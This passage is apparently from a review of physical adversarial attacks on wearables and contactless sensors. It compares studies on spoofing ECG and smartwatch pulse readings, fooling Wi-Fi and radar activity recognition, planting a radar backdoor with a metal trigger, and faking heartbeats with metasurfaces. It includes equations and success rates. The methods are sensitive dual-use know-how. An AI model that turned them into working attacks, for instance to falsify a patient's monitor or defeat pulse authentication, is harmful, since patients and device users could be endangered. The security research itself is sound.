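None of these four studies delivered a physical signal to a worn sensor. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), a survey of 127 papers from 2019 to 2025, found no peer-reviewed study that had tested an adversarial attack on worn motion sensors in hardware. It lists only four papers whose attacks had rigorous physical validation, two on Wi-Fi sensing and two on radar. The surveyed papers averaged 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 3 for how realistic the assumed attacker was.

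The survey's search ended in December 2025, so it would have missed any test published since. The closest physical experiment is still the Fitbit test, which used a tracker that nobody was wearing.

Some of the survey's figures need correcting against the papers it cites:

- It credits the 2019 paper with the tests of transfer between models, people, positions and datasets. Those results come from the later transferability paper.
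- It says that transfer between body positions ranges from 0% to 80%. That range applies to targeted attacks. Attacks that aimed for any error exceeded 90%.
- It reports 50–100% success for an attacker with one hacked sensor. This holds only if the attacker has trained on real readings from the other sensors.
- It gives a rate for transfer from accelerometers to gyroscopes. The 2024 transferability paper cannot support this, because its experiments used only accelerometer data.

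The survey also estimates that success rates are 10–20% lower in hardware tests than in comparable digital tests. Because there are no hardware tests on worn motion sensors, that estimate must come from other technologies, and the drop on a watch may be far larger. The success rates of published road-sign attacks fell by far more than that on commercial cars.

### What a physical attack would need

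The digital attacks of Sah and Ghasemzadeh use a complete window, all 2.56 seconds of movement, to calculate what to add to each reading, including the first. In a live attack, the attacker would have to send the start of the signal before the rest of the movement had happened. The generator of Kurniawan and colleagues is closer to what a live attack requires, because it is defined to calculate each change from the readings so far. But an attacker with only a loudspeaker doesn't have those readings.

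Without live readings, the attacker would need one prepared waveform that works on many different movements. It would also have to work wherever the device happens to start its windows, which the attacker cannot see. Expectation over transformation could in principle find such a waveform. For a repeating signal d and a chosen label t, the software would maximise

E over x and k of [ log P(t | x + dₖ) ],

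where x is a window of the wearer's movement and dₖ is the signal as it appears if the window starts k readings into the pattern. With a pattern of 128 readings, k can take 128 values. A waveform that works for all of them will probably have to be stronger than one made for a single window, just as printed patterns needed larger changes to withstand more conditions. The network in the 2024 study might be fairly easy to fool in this way, because it keeps only each filter's strongest response and largely ignores where in the window it occurred. The study did not test shifted signals.

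Overlapping windows also constrain attacks. Sah and Ghasemzadeh describe windows that overlap by half as good practice. With 128 readings per window, the 100th reading of one window is then the 36th of the next. A digital test can alter the two windows separately, so it might raise that reading in the first and lower it in the second. A real sensor produces only one value at that moment, so even an attacker with full control of the data stream could not make both changes.

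The waveform would also have to look like movement. According to the survey, human activity mostly produces frequencies between 0.5 and 20 Hz, and a device may filter out the rest. The one-step attack moves every reading up or down by the full ε, so its signal can jump between neighbouring readings, and a filter would weaken those jumps. The survey cites other researchers' work in which smoother changes fooled time-series models about as often, but again only in digital tests.

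If the device has a gyroscope, its readings have to be consistent with the accelerometer's. When the wearer turns a wrist by 90° in half a second, the pull of gravity moves from one accelerometer axis to another, and the gyroscope measures an average of 180° per second. If an attacker fakes the change in gravity but not the rotation, the combined readings correspond to an impossible movement. The survey proposes measuring this mismatch by comparing each altered accelerometer reading with the gyroscope's rotation reading. An attacker using sound to fake both would have to drive each sensor at its own resonant frequency and control the aliasing in each. A model that uses only the accelerometer, like those in the 2024 study, would not detect the mismatch.

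The wearer's own movement is another obstacle. Adding movement to a device at rest is relatively easy, as the Fitbit test showed. Making a walking person appear to sit is harder, because the obvious method, cancelling the real acceleration, requires knowing that acceleration at every moment. An adversarial example is supposed to avoid this requirement by exploiting a weakness in the model, but it still has to work on top of arm swings that vary from step to step.

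Hiding a fall would be harder still. A fall is brief, and the attacker cannot know when it will happen, so the signal would have to run all day without causing errors that the wearer notices. The studies provide little evidence about this case, since the 12 activities in MHEALTH do not include falling.

Finally, the signal needs a way in. The survey suggests three possible routes: electromagnetic interference, sound or vibration, and tampering with the hardware or firmware before sale. Motion sensor chips are hard to reach by radio, and a loudspeaker would have to follow a moving wrist at close range. Real vibration avoids the problem of resonance but has to move the device. To produce a peak acceleration a at frequency f, the device must travel a distance of

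a / (2πf)²

to each side of its resting position. For 0.2 g, the smallest limit in the earlier example, that is about 1.2 cm at the rhythm of walking, 2 Hz, and about half a millimetre at 10 Hz. A small vibrating object on the strap might manage the second, but the wearer would probably feel it.

An attacker who tampered with the firmware, or had access to the server that labels the data, could avoid these difficulties by writing the numbers directly. The digital results would then apply, though overlapping windows would still be a problem. But as with a heart-rate stream, such an attacker could send an old recording instead. Sah and Ghasemzadeh point out that any signal with the characteristics of the desired activity will fool a good model.

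## Heart monitors and pulse sensors

Researchers have physically tested several adversarial attacks on heart monitors and pulse sensors, but none on worn motion sensors. They have added false heartbeats to a volunteer's live heart recording, used coloured light to change the pulse that a camera measured, and given smartwatches an artificial pulse. Success rates ranged from under 10% to over 90%.

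### How the two signals arise

An electrocardiogram (ECG) measures the small voltages that the heart's electrical activity produces on the skin. Electrodes pick up these voltages, and filters remove slow drift and the 50 or 60 Hz hum of mains electricity. Software then either labels a stretch of the recording as a whole or splits it into single beats and labels each one. The leads can pick up radio waves, so an attacker may not need to touch the device. An attacker who can open the device can wire a false signal into the circuit, and one with access to the software can rewrite the recording.

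A PPG sensor measures light instead. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Liquid Crystal Mimics Your Heart*, describe the light that reaches the photodiode with a standard law of absorption:

I(t) = I₀ · exp(−Σ εᵢcᵢlᵢ).

I₀ is the intensity of the light from the LED. For each layer of tissue i, εᵢ is how strongly its substance absorbs light, cᵢ is the concentration and lᵢ is the distance the light travels through it. Each heartbeat slightly dims the returning light, I(t). The photodiode measures only I(t), so anything else that dims the light in the same rhythm produces the same readings.

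Wang and colleagues found that about 82% of the sensors they surveyed cancel ambient light, which helps protect them from the obvious attack of shining a flickering lamp at the sensor. These sensors typically take a reading with their LEDs off and subtract it. A watch worn on the wrist also blocks most outside light. A camera that measures the pulse from a distance has neither protection, because it depends on the light in the room.

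### Digital attacks on ECGs

Attacks on stored ECGs almost always work. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *ECGadv*, attacked a neural network that classifies heart rhythms, with full knowledge of the network, and made it give the label they chose 99.9% of the time. Limiting the size of each change, as image attacks do, was not enough to hide the attack, because people notice small jagged changes in a line much more easily than in a picture. The researchers therefore kept the added signal d smooth by minimising

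variance of (dᵢ − dᵢ₋₁),

which measures how unevenly the added signal changes from one sample to the next. Adding the same amount to every sample scores zero, because it moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

An attacker who can rewrite an ECG could substitute another person's instead of crafting an adversarial example. Chen and colleagues answer that ECGs are almost as individual as fingerprints, so a system could detect the substitution by comparing the new recording with the patient's earlier ones. An attacker could evade that check by replaying the patient's own data, but a healthy patient has no earlier recording of a rhythm disorder to replay. Faking a disorder is therefore one of the few cases in which an attacker with full write access has a reason to prefer an adversarial example.

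In the same study, the researchers also designed a signal to inject during a measurement. They simulated an attacker who does not know when the recording starts, a device that filters the signal, and a patient whose heartbeat differs from the one used in the design, and still reported 99.64% success. They had no equipment for a physical test, but suggested that an attacker could deliver the signal by radio. Chen and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which researchers disturbed the readings of cardiac devices with low-power electromagnetic waves. That experiment showed that an outside signal can enter such a device, but its signals were not designed to fool a classifier.

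### False heartbeats in a live recording

Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, sent a signal designed to fool a classifier into a real circuit, though through a wire. They targeted a classifier that they had trained on a public database and knew completely. It sorted single heartbeats into five classes with 93.4% accuracy. They tried to make it label normal beats as class S (premature beats that start in or near the heart's upper chambers) or class V (premature beats from the lower chambers).

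For each class they designed one short waveform, an "adversarial beat", to add to any heartbeat. The software looked for the waveform a that maximises

E over b and x of [ log P(t | b + T(a; x)) ] − λ · Σ M(f) · |F(a; f)|.

Here b is a heartbeat of any class, T(a; x) is the waveform shifted in time by x, and t is the label the attacker wants. The first term is expectation over transformation, with shifts in time instead of changes in camera angle. In the second term, F(a; f) is the waveform's strength at frequency f, and M(f) is 1 for frequencies that the monitor filters out and 0 for the rest. This term steers the attack software away from the filtered frequencies, which would never reach the classifier. The waveform also had to stay small, because the software that separates the beats would count a tall one as an extra heartbeat.

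The volunteer, who had no heart disorder, wore an electrode on the chest. A circuit board amplified and filtered the signal. A laptop monitored the signal for five seconds to measure the height and spacing of the beats, then scaled the adversarial beat to match and played it in the same rhythm. An audio mixer added the adversarial beats to the real ECG just before the signal was digitized. Each trial lasted 120 seconds and included 40 injections. The researchers ran ten trials with the S waveform, ten with the V waveform and ten with no injection.

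| Chosen label | Success per beat in the digital test | Extra beats with that label per trial | Success per injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 65.4% | about 5 of 40 | about 13% |
| V | 56.2% | about 3 of 40 | about 8% |

The attack lost most of its success in the physical step, even with a direct wire, a volunteer at rest and full knowledge of the model. Ono and colleagues blame hardware noise and the use of an average beat length when real heartbeats vary. They also point out that a waveform landing on a tall peak changes the height of the beat, which the software uses to rescale it. Even the figure for class S is uncertain. The classifier mislabelled about 7.8% of beats without any injection, marking normal ones as S, and the researchers calculated success by comparing totals with and without the attack, so they did not identify which injections had worked.

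Ono and colleagues argue that a fraudulent doctor would need only a few successes. But single premature beats of this kind are usually harmless, and they say it takes three or four in a row to suggest a problem. If each injection had an independent one-in-eight chance, three in a row would succeed about once in 500 tries. That is unlikely in a two-minute recording but likely in one that lasts all day. The attack would still fail if a specialist looked at the trace, because the added waveforms are visible. They conclude that only hospital staff with access to both the device and the details of the model could realistically do this.

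This laboratory experiment physically tested the signal, but not a way for an outside attacker to inject it. No published experiment covered here has sent an adversarial heartbeat into an ECG by radio.

### Coloured light and a camera

A face changes colour slightly with every heartbeat, so software can work out a pulse rate from video. In *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021) tried to make such software report a rate of their choice.

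In a digital test on videos of 11 people, changing each colour value by at most one step on a scale of 0 to 255 made a neural network called RPNet report the attacker's chosen pulse rate almost exactly. The attack was then limited to what a simple lamp can do: it could add light but not remove it, it had to light the whole face equally, and its flicker could not depend on the person's real pulse. The reading was still within about 5 beats per minute of the target on average.

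For the physical laboratory test, the researchers put a coloured LED just below the chin of each of four people, outside the camera's view. Each person sat for five two-minute videos, one without the attack and four with the LED flickering at 40, 120, 200 or 300 beats per minute. The researchers had designed the light for RPNet but also tried it on two older methods, CHROM and POS, which combine the colour channels by formula. The table gives average errors in beats per minute.

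| Method | Error without attack | Error under attack | Distance from the attacker's target | Time spent closer to the target than to the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPNet | 0.06 | 26.90 | 84.22 | 29.8% |
| CHROM | 0.16 | 2.69 | 108.55 | 5.9% |
| POS | 0.07 | 102.82 | 8.26 | 93.0% |

The attack on RPNet probably controlled some readings and left others unchanged. In the RPNet row, the average error was 26.9 from the true pulse, enough to make a heart-rate monitor useless, and 84.22 from the target. The two errors add up to about 111 for all three methods. That is the average distance between the four targets and a true pulse of about 68, so the readings must nearly always have been at the true rate, at the target or somewhere in between. Speth and colleagues also observed that the attack on RPNet tended either to work or to fail completely. The software reports the strongest rhythm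 in a 30-second stretch of video, which is either the real pulse or the LED's.

The average of 84.22 therefore comes mostly from videos in which the attack had no effect. Much of it comes from the target of 300 beats per minute, a rate no resting heart reaches, which the researchers included to see how far they could go. With a true pulse of 68, complete failure at that target alone adds 58 to the average.

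Disrupting a reading is still easier than choosing it, because an attacker who wants any wrong reading can use whichever target works best. RPNet's readings often followed the LED at 120 and 200 beats per minute but did not at 40 or 300. An attacker could therefore have made the monitor unreliable by setting the LED to 120, but would have failed to make a healthy heart look dangerously slow. Similarly, class S was easier to fake than class V in the ECG experiment, and attacks on activity recognition caused errors far more often than they produced a chosen label.

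The POS row shows that control is not always difficult. The same light, designed for a different model, brought the POS reading to within about 8 beats of the target. An attacker who doesn't know which method a product uses could get complete control or almost no effect. When the researchers moved the LED towards a face in steps, it had no effect until it reached a certain distance, where it took over the reading. A brighter lamp than their single LED might work from further away, but the person would be more likely to see it.

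The researchers also pointed the LED at a 3D-printed mask, which has no pulse of its own. RPNet's reading was on average within half a beat per minute of the target. This is a problem for face-recognition systems that look for a pulse to check that a face is alive. It also suggests that the person's real heartbeat was the main obstacle in the other videos. Attacks on PPG sensors likewise work best on a watch lying on a table, where there is no heartbeat to measure.

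### An artificial pulse for watches

Wang and colleagues built a device called FakePPG around a small liquid-crystal panel that becomes more or less transparent as the voltage across it changes. The attacker holds the device over the sensor. Light from the sensor's LED passes through the panel, bounces off a backing and returns through the panel to the photodiode. If the panel darkens and clears in the right pattern, the photodiode records a pulse. Cancelling ambient light doesn't prevent this, because the light comes from the sensor's own LED.

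The attacker needs a recording of several seconds of the victim's pulse, perhaps from leaked health data or a video of the face. Software describes each beat as a sum of three bell-shaped curves and adjusts them until the signal that the panel produces on a similar sensor, owned by the attacker, closely matches the recording. The software can then space the beats as in public recordings of healthy people or of people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke.

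The researchers first attacked three commercial sensor modules connected to their own software, using pulse data from 36 people. They then attacked finished products: an Apple and a Huawei smartwatch, a Samsung phone with a pulse sensor, a medical-grade fingertip oximeter and two independent heart-rate apps.

| Attack | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythm, own software | 30–45 second recordings that received the chosen label, healthy or atrial fibrillation | 96.7% |
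| Identity, own software | People impersonated within ten attempts of 5–8 seconds | 91.2% |
| Identity, own software | Single attempts that succeeded | about 60% |
| Heart rate, products | Attempts that gave a reading within 5% of the target | 90% |
| Heart rhythm, products | Attempts that gave the desired record or alert | 80% |

If every attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed for more than 99.9% of people. The actual figure was 91.2%, so failures were concentrated in certain people. On one noisy sensor, the attack worked for 94% of men but only 70% of women, whose pulse signal at the fingertip was weaker.

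The product results are the strongest evidence in this section because the researchers chose the readings rather than just disturbing them. They made the Huawei watch record a risk of atrial fibrillation in some attempts and a normal result in others. They counted a product as fooled if at least one attempt in five worked, and every product met that standard. Most failures occurred because a watch detected no wearer and stopped measuring. To prevent this, the researchers either imitated skin behind the panel or slid the panel between a real wrist and the watch.

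The attack needs almost direct contact. Its success rate per attempt stayed above 50% only up to 5 cm for one sensor module, 2 cm for another and 1 cm for the third. Holding the panel by hand instead of fixing it to a stand cut this rate from 92.78% to 60.41%. Angles up to about 60° made little difference.

A watch's owner can easily meet these conditions, as can a thief or someone who finds the watch on a charger. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a carer could falsify readings while a patient sleeps, hiding real symptoms or causing false alarms. The carer would have to slip the panel under the strap without waking the patient and leave it there. The experiments do not show that this would work, because they used willing participants or devices that nobody was wearing.

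FakePPG also cannot fake a change in blood oxygen. Oximeters calculate oxygen by comparing how blood absorbs red and infrared light, and FakePPG cannot vary the two signals separately. It did fool the fingertip oximeter's pulse reading, which does not depend on that comparison.

### The pulse as a password

Researchers have proposed unlocking wearables with the wearer's pulse, arguing that its shape varies between people and that it is harder to copy than a face or a fingerprint. Few products have such a lock, so Wang and colleagues did not attack one in a product. Two recent designs are based on the assumption that an attacker cannot imitate a pulse accurately.

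In *Know Me by My Pulse*, Shao, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a wristband that continuously checks its wearer's identity from their pulse. In a study of 26 people, it wrongly accepted someone else 0.48% of the time. In live tests, 20 users each handed the band to two other people, and it rejected all of them once the sensor had warmed up. The tests used only people's own pulses, so they show that the band seldom mistakes one person for another, but not that it can detect a forged pulse. Shao and colleagues write that copying a live pulse would probably require an artificial arm with fluid moving through it, which they consider "far beyond current commodity threat models". They suggest three defences against imitation but did not test them.

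*PPG as a Bridge* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the owner's pulse to unlock a ring, earphone, wristband or pair of glasses. When the owner unlocks a phone with their face, its camera also measures their pulse, and software checks whether the wearable is measuring the same pulse at the same moment. In a study of 33 people, the system's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for rightful owners and for other people, was 95.5%. The researchers considered a thief who wears the stolen device and one who feeds it an old recording of the owner's pulse. They excluded precise imitation because people cannot control their heartbeat voluntarily. To check this, they asked participants to match another person's heart rate through deep breathing or light exercise, and the participants could not.

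A cheap panel produced convincing pulses on ordinary sensors without a living body or an artificial arm. An attacker also may not need a sample of the same kind of signal. *Biosignal Authentication Considered Harmful Today* (2024) reports that its method for converting one type of heart signal into another fooled many authentication systems more than half the time within ten attempts. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier work of this type for not explaining how a false signal would get into the sensor, and FakePPG provides a way to do this.

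The two designs may still be safe from FakePPG in its present form, though not for the reasons their designers give. Shao and colleagues' wristband measures two green signals, one red and one infrared. Their model identified people correctly in 88% of time windows when it used all four signals, but in only about 43.5% when it used a single green one. It evidently relies on differences between the signals, and FakePPG cannot control the colours separately. It is therefore reasonable to guess that the band would resist the attack, but nobody has tested the panel on it.

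Timing protects the system of Liu and colleagues, because a copy of yesterday's pulse has the right shape but its beats don't coincide with those the phone measures today. A thief would need to measure the owner's pulse live, for example with a camera, and drive the panel from it with very little delay. The study's experiment with breathing and exercise did not test this attack, which does not use the thief's own pulse. Both steps have been done separately, but none of these studies combined them.

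Calil Faleiros and de Oliveira Filho (2026), in *HHK*, take FakePPG into account. In their system, two devices on the same body each measure the intervals between heartbeats and use them to agree on a secret key. They note that a forger would have to reproduce the live sequence of beats at both points on the body, to within 300 milliseconds, for a full two minutes. They see a stronger threat in a camera that reads the timing of the beats.

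An even simpler attack worked on their own system. The intervals between a resting heart's beats vary so little within two minutes that an attacker can guess most of the sequence from the average heart rate. The devices also exchange correction data openly, which helps the attacker fix wrong guesses. In a digital test on recordings of 16 people on a day trip, an eavesdropper who knew only the average heart rate recovered 39.4% of the keys. Because this attack needs neither a sensor nor a panel, it hardly matters for this design whether anyone can imitate a pulse.

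## Radar and Wi-Fi sensing of people

Radar and Wi-Fi systems can measure a person's movement, breathing and heartbeat from across a room, using radio waves that the body reflects. These waves travel through open space, so an attacker can add to them or change them without touching the sensor. The FakePPG attack on pulse sensors, by contrast, works only within a few centimetres.

### How radio waves reveal a heartbeat

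*PrivyWave* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes how millimetre-wave radar measures a pulse. The radar sends out a chirp, a wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen further, and the difference between the outgoing and returning frequencies gives the distance. A radar whose chirp spans a frequency range B can separate objects that are c/(2B) apart, where c is the speed of light. If B is 4 GHz, that is just under 4 cm.

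A heartbeat moves the chest by less than a millimetre, so the software also tracks the echo's phase, its position in the wave cycle. If the chest moves by x, the path there and back changes by 2x, and the phase changes by

φ = 4πx/λ, where λ is the wavelength.

At 77 GHz the wavelength is about 3.9 mm, so a movement of 0.1 mm shifts the phase of the reflected signal by about 18°. The radar repeats the measurement every 20 to 50 milliseconds. Software then looks for rhythms of 0.1 to 0.5 cycles per second for breathing and 0.8 to 2 for the heart. It does not check that the movement comes from a heart, so a metal plate moving back and forth once a second at the right distance would also give a pulse of 60 beats per minute.

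Wi-Fi sensing uses ordinary network traffic. Each packet begins with pilot symbols, a fixed pattern that the receiver knows in advance. In each of 52 narrow frequency bands, the receiver gets

y = hx + n,

where x is the pilot symbol, h describes how the room changed it, and n is noise. Dividing y by x gives an estimate of h, which engineers call channel state information (CSI). The receiver needs CSI to decode the rest of the packet. A person moving through the room changes the reflections and therefore the CSI, and a neural network can learn which changes go with walking or sitting.

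### Three physical tests on activity recognition

Researchers have attacked these measurements at different points. *IS-WARS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues) used interference from ZigBee, a low-power radio protocol for smart-home devices. *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) altered the Wi-Fi packets. *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bi, Singha and colleagues, 2025) attached metal to the person in front of a radar. All three were physical laboratory tests on prototypes, with recognition models that the researchers had trained themselves.

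| | Huang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Bi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | A ZigBee transmitter nearby and the ability to overhear Wi-Fi traffic | Control of the router's firmware and full knowledge of the model | A share of the training data and knowledge of the model's design |
| Place | One room, 3 × 5 m | A flat, an office and a balcony, each 25–28 m² | Trained in a hallway, attacked in a classroom |
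| Distance | 1.5 m between Wi-Fi sender and receiver | 2 m between sender and receiver | 0.8–2 m between person and radar |
| People | 20, of whom 10 took part in the recognition test | 35 | 3 |
| Equipment attacked | Phones with modified firmware | Research radios | Radar evaluation board |
| Result | Accuracy fell from 93% to 53% | 90.47% of activity samples got the chosen label | 84% of gestures got the chosen label |

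The last row uses two definitions of success. Huang and colleagues counted any error as a success, while the other two groups forced a particular answer, which is usually harder.

### Interference from another protocol

A Wi-Fi receiver cannot decode ZigBee signals, so it includes their power in its measurement of how the room affects the Wi-Fi signal, and its estimate of h is wrong. If the interference is too strong, Wi-Fi devices wait for it to stop or discard the damaged packets, and the false estimates never reach the recognition software. The attacker therefore monitors the Wi-Fi traffic while adjusting the transmitter's power and position, looking for a level of interference that distorts the CSI but lets the packets through.

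A comparison with harmless ZigBee traffic shows how much this adjustment adds:

| | Packets received | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No ZigBee traffic | 87.63% | 93% |
| Harmless ZigBee device | 49.11% | 76% |
| Attacker | 84.10% | 53% |

An ordinary smart-home device could account for 17 of the 40 percentage points of lost accuracy. The attack caused more errors than the device but far less packet loss, so a user would be less likely to notice a slow connection. Huang and colleagues call 53% accuracy close to random guessing, but with five activity labels, guessing would be right only about 20% of the time. The recordings made under attack total only 2,500 seconds.

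People at rest were the easiest to misclassify, with 61.25% of their samples mislabeled. Other gentle activities were seldom mislabeled as rest, because the interference adds fluctuations to the signal. As with accelerometers, adding false movement seems easier than hiding real movement.

The transmitter doesn't need a clear view of the receiver to distort the signal. When the researchers moved it slowly behind a door, it distorted the signal less than a moving transmitter in plain sight but more than a stationary one. They did not report how this affected recognition accuracy.

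### Altered Wi-Fi packets

Li and colleagues exploited the way a Wi-Fi receiver measures the room's effect on a signal, h, which is to divide the signal it receives by the pilot symbol the router is expected to send, x. If the router multiplies the pilot symbol by α, the receiver gets αhx and its estimate becomes αh. In a check with two research radios, tripling one pilot symbol raised the estimate almost exactly threefold, from 1.19 to 3.59. An attacker who chooses a factor for each of the 52 bands can impose a pattern on the channel state information (CSI).

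The attacker doesn't know in advance who will be in the room or what they will do, so the researchers designed a universal perturbation for each target label, a single set of factors intended to work on every person and activity. They optimised each one on recordings of many activities and added background noise from the empty rooms, much as expectation over transformation adds random camera angles. They also limited the factors so that receivers could still decode the packets.

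The router can apply the same factors to every packet, so the attacker does not have to match the attack to the start of a movement or of the software's time windows. An attacker using sound to fool a worn accelerometer does not have this advantage.

Without an attack, the model gave the attacker's label to only 0.58% of samples, so the altered packets account for nearly all of the 90.47%. The researchers also attacked a model that identifies people by how they move, and that model named the person they had chosen in 83.83% of samples.

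The main obstacle is getting control of the router. Li and colleagues suggest installing malicious firmware by hand in a public building, or sending it over the internet as a false update, since many routers do not properly check where updates come from. An attacker who sends a false update could be in another country. They could also disrupt the household's internet connection, which may be more useful to them than a false activity label.

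Both Wi-Fi papers warn that an attacker could hide an older person's fall, but neither tested falls. Li and colleagues describe their 2024 attack as the first physical one on Wi-Fi sensing with deep learning, which is true only in a narrow sense. The interference study appeared in 2021, and the survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) credits other researchers with the first physical attack, which jammed the signal. The 2024 attack is distinctive because it controls the label the model assigns while leaving the Wi-Fi connection usable.

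### Universal perturbations and tags against radar

The evidence for universal perturbations against millimetre-wave radar is so far weaker. Bi and colleagues classify one such attack, by Xie and colleagues, as digital. The attacker would have to break into the computer that processes the radar data and change the data there, so there is no room size or distance to report. Bi and colleagues considered it an unsolved problem to produce a real radio signal with the same effect.

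A physical attack can instead falsify the radar's basic measurements with unpowered objects placed in the scene. Chen, Li and Chen (2023) built MetaWave, a set of tags made of metamaterial, whose fine structure changes how it reflects radio waves. In tests that included 20 real environments, the tags falsified a radar's measurements of distance with up to 97% success, angle with up to 96% and speed with up to 91%. However, a false distance or speed does not necessarily produce the activity label an attacker wants.

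### A metal reflector as a trigger

In a backdoor attack, the attacker contributes mislabeled training examples that contain a particular signal, called the trigger. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears, then outputs the label the attacker chose. Radar recordings of people are scarce, so a developer may accept training data from strangers, including an attacker.

Bi and colleagues used a square of aluminium as the trigger. Their model recognised six hand gestures, such as pushing and pulling, from sequences of 32 radar images. The attack had three stages:

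1. The researchers trained a substitute model and measured how much each of the 32 images contributed to its decisions.
2. They simulated radar reflections from a 3D model of the body to find where the metal would change those images most.
3. They replaced the eight most important images in some training examples with images that included the reflector, and gave the examples the wrong label.

Someone wearing the metal reflector could then push and have the model report a pull. Choosing the images and the position carefully raised the success rate from 48% to 84%. Reflectors about 5 cm and 10 cm square worked equally well. The attack still succeeded 82% of the time with the reflector hidden under clothing, because radar passes through fabric.

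The attack changed a push into a pull, its mirror image, more easily than into a swipe to the right or a circular movement, where it succeeded a little over 60% and 70% of the time, respectively. These rates are averages over 30 rounds of training.

The attacker needs more influence over the training data than the paper's phrase "a small portion" suggests. The main results use an injection rate of 0.4. This could mean that the attacker supplies 40% of the whole dataset, or 40% of the examples of one gesture, which would be about 7% of a dataset with six equally common gestures. The poisoned models also recognised only about 90% to 95% of ordinary gestures, compared with 99.42% for the clean model, and a careful developer might investigate the drop.

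As in the clothing studies, the person wearing the pattern is the attacker and the sensor belongs to someone else.

### A false heartbeat for privacy

Radar can measure someone's pulse without their knowledge, and several groups have built devices to prevent this. *MetaHeart* (Zivanovic, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used a programmable metasurface, a flat panel whose reflection a computer can control. The panel can imitate a chest movement of x without moving. It shifts the phase of the reflected wave by 4πx/λ, which the radar's formula converts into a movement of x.

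Rice University's *Scientists camouflage heart rate from invasive radar-based surveillance* (2026) reports that a panel deceived a 77 GHz radar in the laboratory with an accuracy above 98%. The user can program any heartbeat pattern. The panel worked when a person was in front of the radar, and when nobody was there it made the radar detect a person who did not exist. The announcement gives neither the distance nor the number of people tested, so the figure is weak evidence of how the panel would perform in an ordinary room.

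Zivanovic and colleagues studied where in the monitored area the panel could still deceive the radar, and found that its position matters. One likely reason is that the radar can distinguish signals from different distances. If the panel is a metre behind the person, the radar can receive two heartbeats from two places, and the result depends on which one the software selects.

Gao and colleagues built PrivyWave, a soft air-driven device that fits in a pocket and moves in the rhythm of several false heartbeats. An unauthorised radar cannot distinguish the real rhythm from the false ones. An authorised radar uses a secret key to identify the false rhythms and filter them out. In a study of 13 people, the average error was 21.3 beats per minute without the key and 5.8 with it. The device also provided protection in tests at distances from 30 to 150 cm. Because it physically moves, it also works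 against sensors that use sound, where the errors were 42.0 beats per minute without the key and 9.7 with it.

### When the radar is a patient monitor

MetaHeart falsifies a radar's pulse reading in the same way whether the radar belongs to a spy or a hospital. Its use is a defence when the person being measured wants to keep their pulse private, but an attack when someone else uses it on a person who depends on the radar to call for help.

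Researchers already use contactless monitoring for medical purposes. Gao and colleagues mention systems that detect sleep apnoea, opioid overdose and cardiac arrest. The cardiac arrest system can also call the emergency services. *Learning to Assess Heartbeat Observability for mmWave Heart-Rate Sensing* (2026) cites a study of continuous radar monitoring in an intensive care unit, and *An Overview of Algorithms for Contactless Cardiac Feature Extraction from Radar Signals* (2025) cites a feasibility study with newborns in intensive care.

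A panel that simulates a steady heartbeat could prevent a contactless heart monitor from detecting that a patient's heart had stopped, and one that simulates a dangerously slow heartbeat could cause a false alarm. The ability to simulate a person is especially worrying here because the false signal does not depend on a living patient's pulse.

None of these studies tested an attack on a patient monitor. An attacker would have to leave a panel near the bed, where staff might see it. Intensive care patients also usually have electrodes on their chests, so their ECG would not match the radar reading. The danger would be greater in a home where radar is the only monitor. A key like PrivyWave's might let patients stay hidden from other people's radars while their own still works, though an average error of 5.8 beats per minute is large for medical use.

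### Sensors worn on the body

These attacks had to work through real radio signals, so they are better evidence of real-world feasibility than most digital attacks on activity recognition. But they depend on an open path between the sensor and the person. A radar receives whatever the room reflects, including an attacker's signal of the kind it was designed to receive. A reflector across the room doesn't affect an accelerometer or a pulse sensor pressed against the skin, so the success rates of 84% to 98% don't estimate the risk to those wearable sensors.

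The backdoor is more likely to carry over from radar to watches, because it enters through the training data. A company that accepts movement recordings from outsiders could train a compromised model as easily for a watch as for a radar. The trigger would have to be something the watch can measure, perhaps an unusual flick of the wrist. The wearer would normally have to perform it, so the attack would suit someone cheating an exercise scheme better than someone attacking a stranger. None of the radio studies tested such a trigger.

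A worn device would also be exposed if it used Wi-Fi sensing itself. Li and colleagues point out that the receiver in such a system is often a phone or a wearable. A watch that calculated CSI from a compromised router's packets would receive the altered pilot symbols. However, their receiver was stationary during the tests, and the swing of a wearer's arm would constantly change the CSI.

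## Headsets, smart glasses and voice assistants

Headsets and smart glasses have cameras, motion sensors and microphones, and software interprets their readings before the wearer sees or hears a result. An attacker can aim sound at the motion sensors, put text in front of the camera or feed altered audio to the voice assistant. These attacks require very different amounts of control over the signal.

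### How a headset tracks its own position

A headset has to keep calculating its own position so that a virtual object stays in one place in a real room. Its cameras follow fixed features, such as the corner of a table, and its accelerometer and gyroscope measure movement between camera images. Engineers call this simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM).

The software turns acceleration into position by adding up the readings twice, so the position error from a steady false acceleration a grows with the square of the time t:

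error = ½at².

Uncorrected, a false acceleration of 2.1 m/s² would put a headset's estimated position off by 105 metres after ten seconds. In a digital test in *Siren Song*, a false acceleration of that size during a ten-second walk shifted the final estimated position by only about 1.1 metres, because the tracking software used genuine camera images to correct most of the error.

### Sound against two commercial headsets

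A constant offset is easy to add to stored data but hard to produce with sound. In the digital tests, the researchers added such offsets to recorded movements and ran the altered data through two open-source tracking programs. Moderate offsets pushed the estimated position to one side. With large offsets, one program lost track and restarted from its original position, while the other's estimate drifted without limit, so virtual objects flew out of view.

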